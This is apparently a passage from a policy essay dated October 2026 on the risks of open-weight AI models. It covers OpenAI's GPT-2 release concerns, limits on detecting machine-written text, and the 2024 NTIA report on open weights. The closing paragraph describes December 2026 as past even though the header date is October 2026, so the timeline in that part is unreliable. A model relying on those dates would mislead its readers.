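| October 2026 | Lambert: open models are unlikely to cause substantial harm of a new kind | Consistent with the NCSC's report so far, though Lambert is less sure |

OpenAI was right in 2019 that GPT-2 could write convincing text. It reported that in one test by its partners at Cornell, 72 per cent of readers found the model's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. The mistake was to assume that convincing text was what propagandists lacked, when they also need an audience. In May 2024, OpenAI said that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from using its closed models, which were much better than GPT-2, and that the campaigns did not seem to have gained a meaningfully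 larger audience by using them. Hacking is different because many exploits work without persuading anyone.

OpenAI's concern about detection has held up better. OpenAI reported that programs for identifying machine-written text had accuracies in the low to mid-90s, and said a useful one would need at least 99.9 per cent. If a model wrote 1 per cent of a million posts, a program with 95 per cent accuracy would correctly flag 9,500 of them but also wrongly flag 49,500 posts written by people. OpenAI withdrew a later detector in 2023 because it was too inaccurate.

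OpenAI was also right to expect that others would soon copy the model, and a lead of a few months is still normal. But OpenAI's staged release took nine months, while Z.ai waited 11 days with a far more dangerous model.

### The 2024 NTIA report

The US government's main study of the question is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule out future ones. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence of marginal risk, evaluate it against set thresholds, and restrict access only if the evidence called for it.

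The NTIA's view of the benefits still holds, and open models have become more useful to researchers, small companies and defenders since 2024. The NTIA also judged that the evidence of risk was too weak. That judgement is out of date for hacking, given the tests of GLM-5.3 and the NCSC's report. The evidence on biological weapons remains thin, partly because few developers publish the results of worst-case tests.

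The advice also assumed that the government could recognise a danger in time to act, but CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 came too late for that. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that earlier testing is possible, but it depended on the developer's cooperation. The government also does not appear to have published a threshold for restricting a model's weights.

The largest change is who publishes the strongest open models. A week before the NTIA's report, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Raschka places 71 days behind the best closed model of the time. A US restriction at that time could have covered the leading open-weight developer. By December 2026 the leader was Moonshot, a Chinese company. The US government can make it harder for Americans to use Moonshot's models, but it can't stop Moonshot from publishing them.
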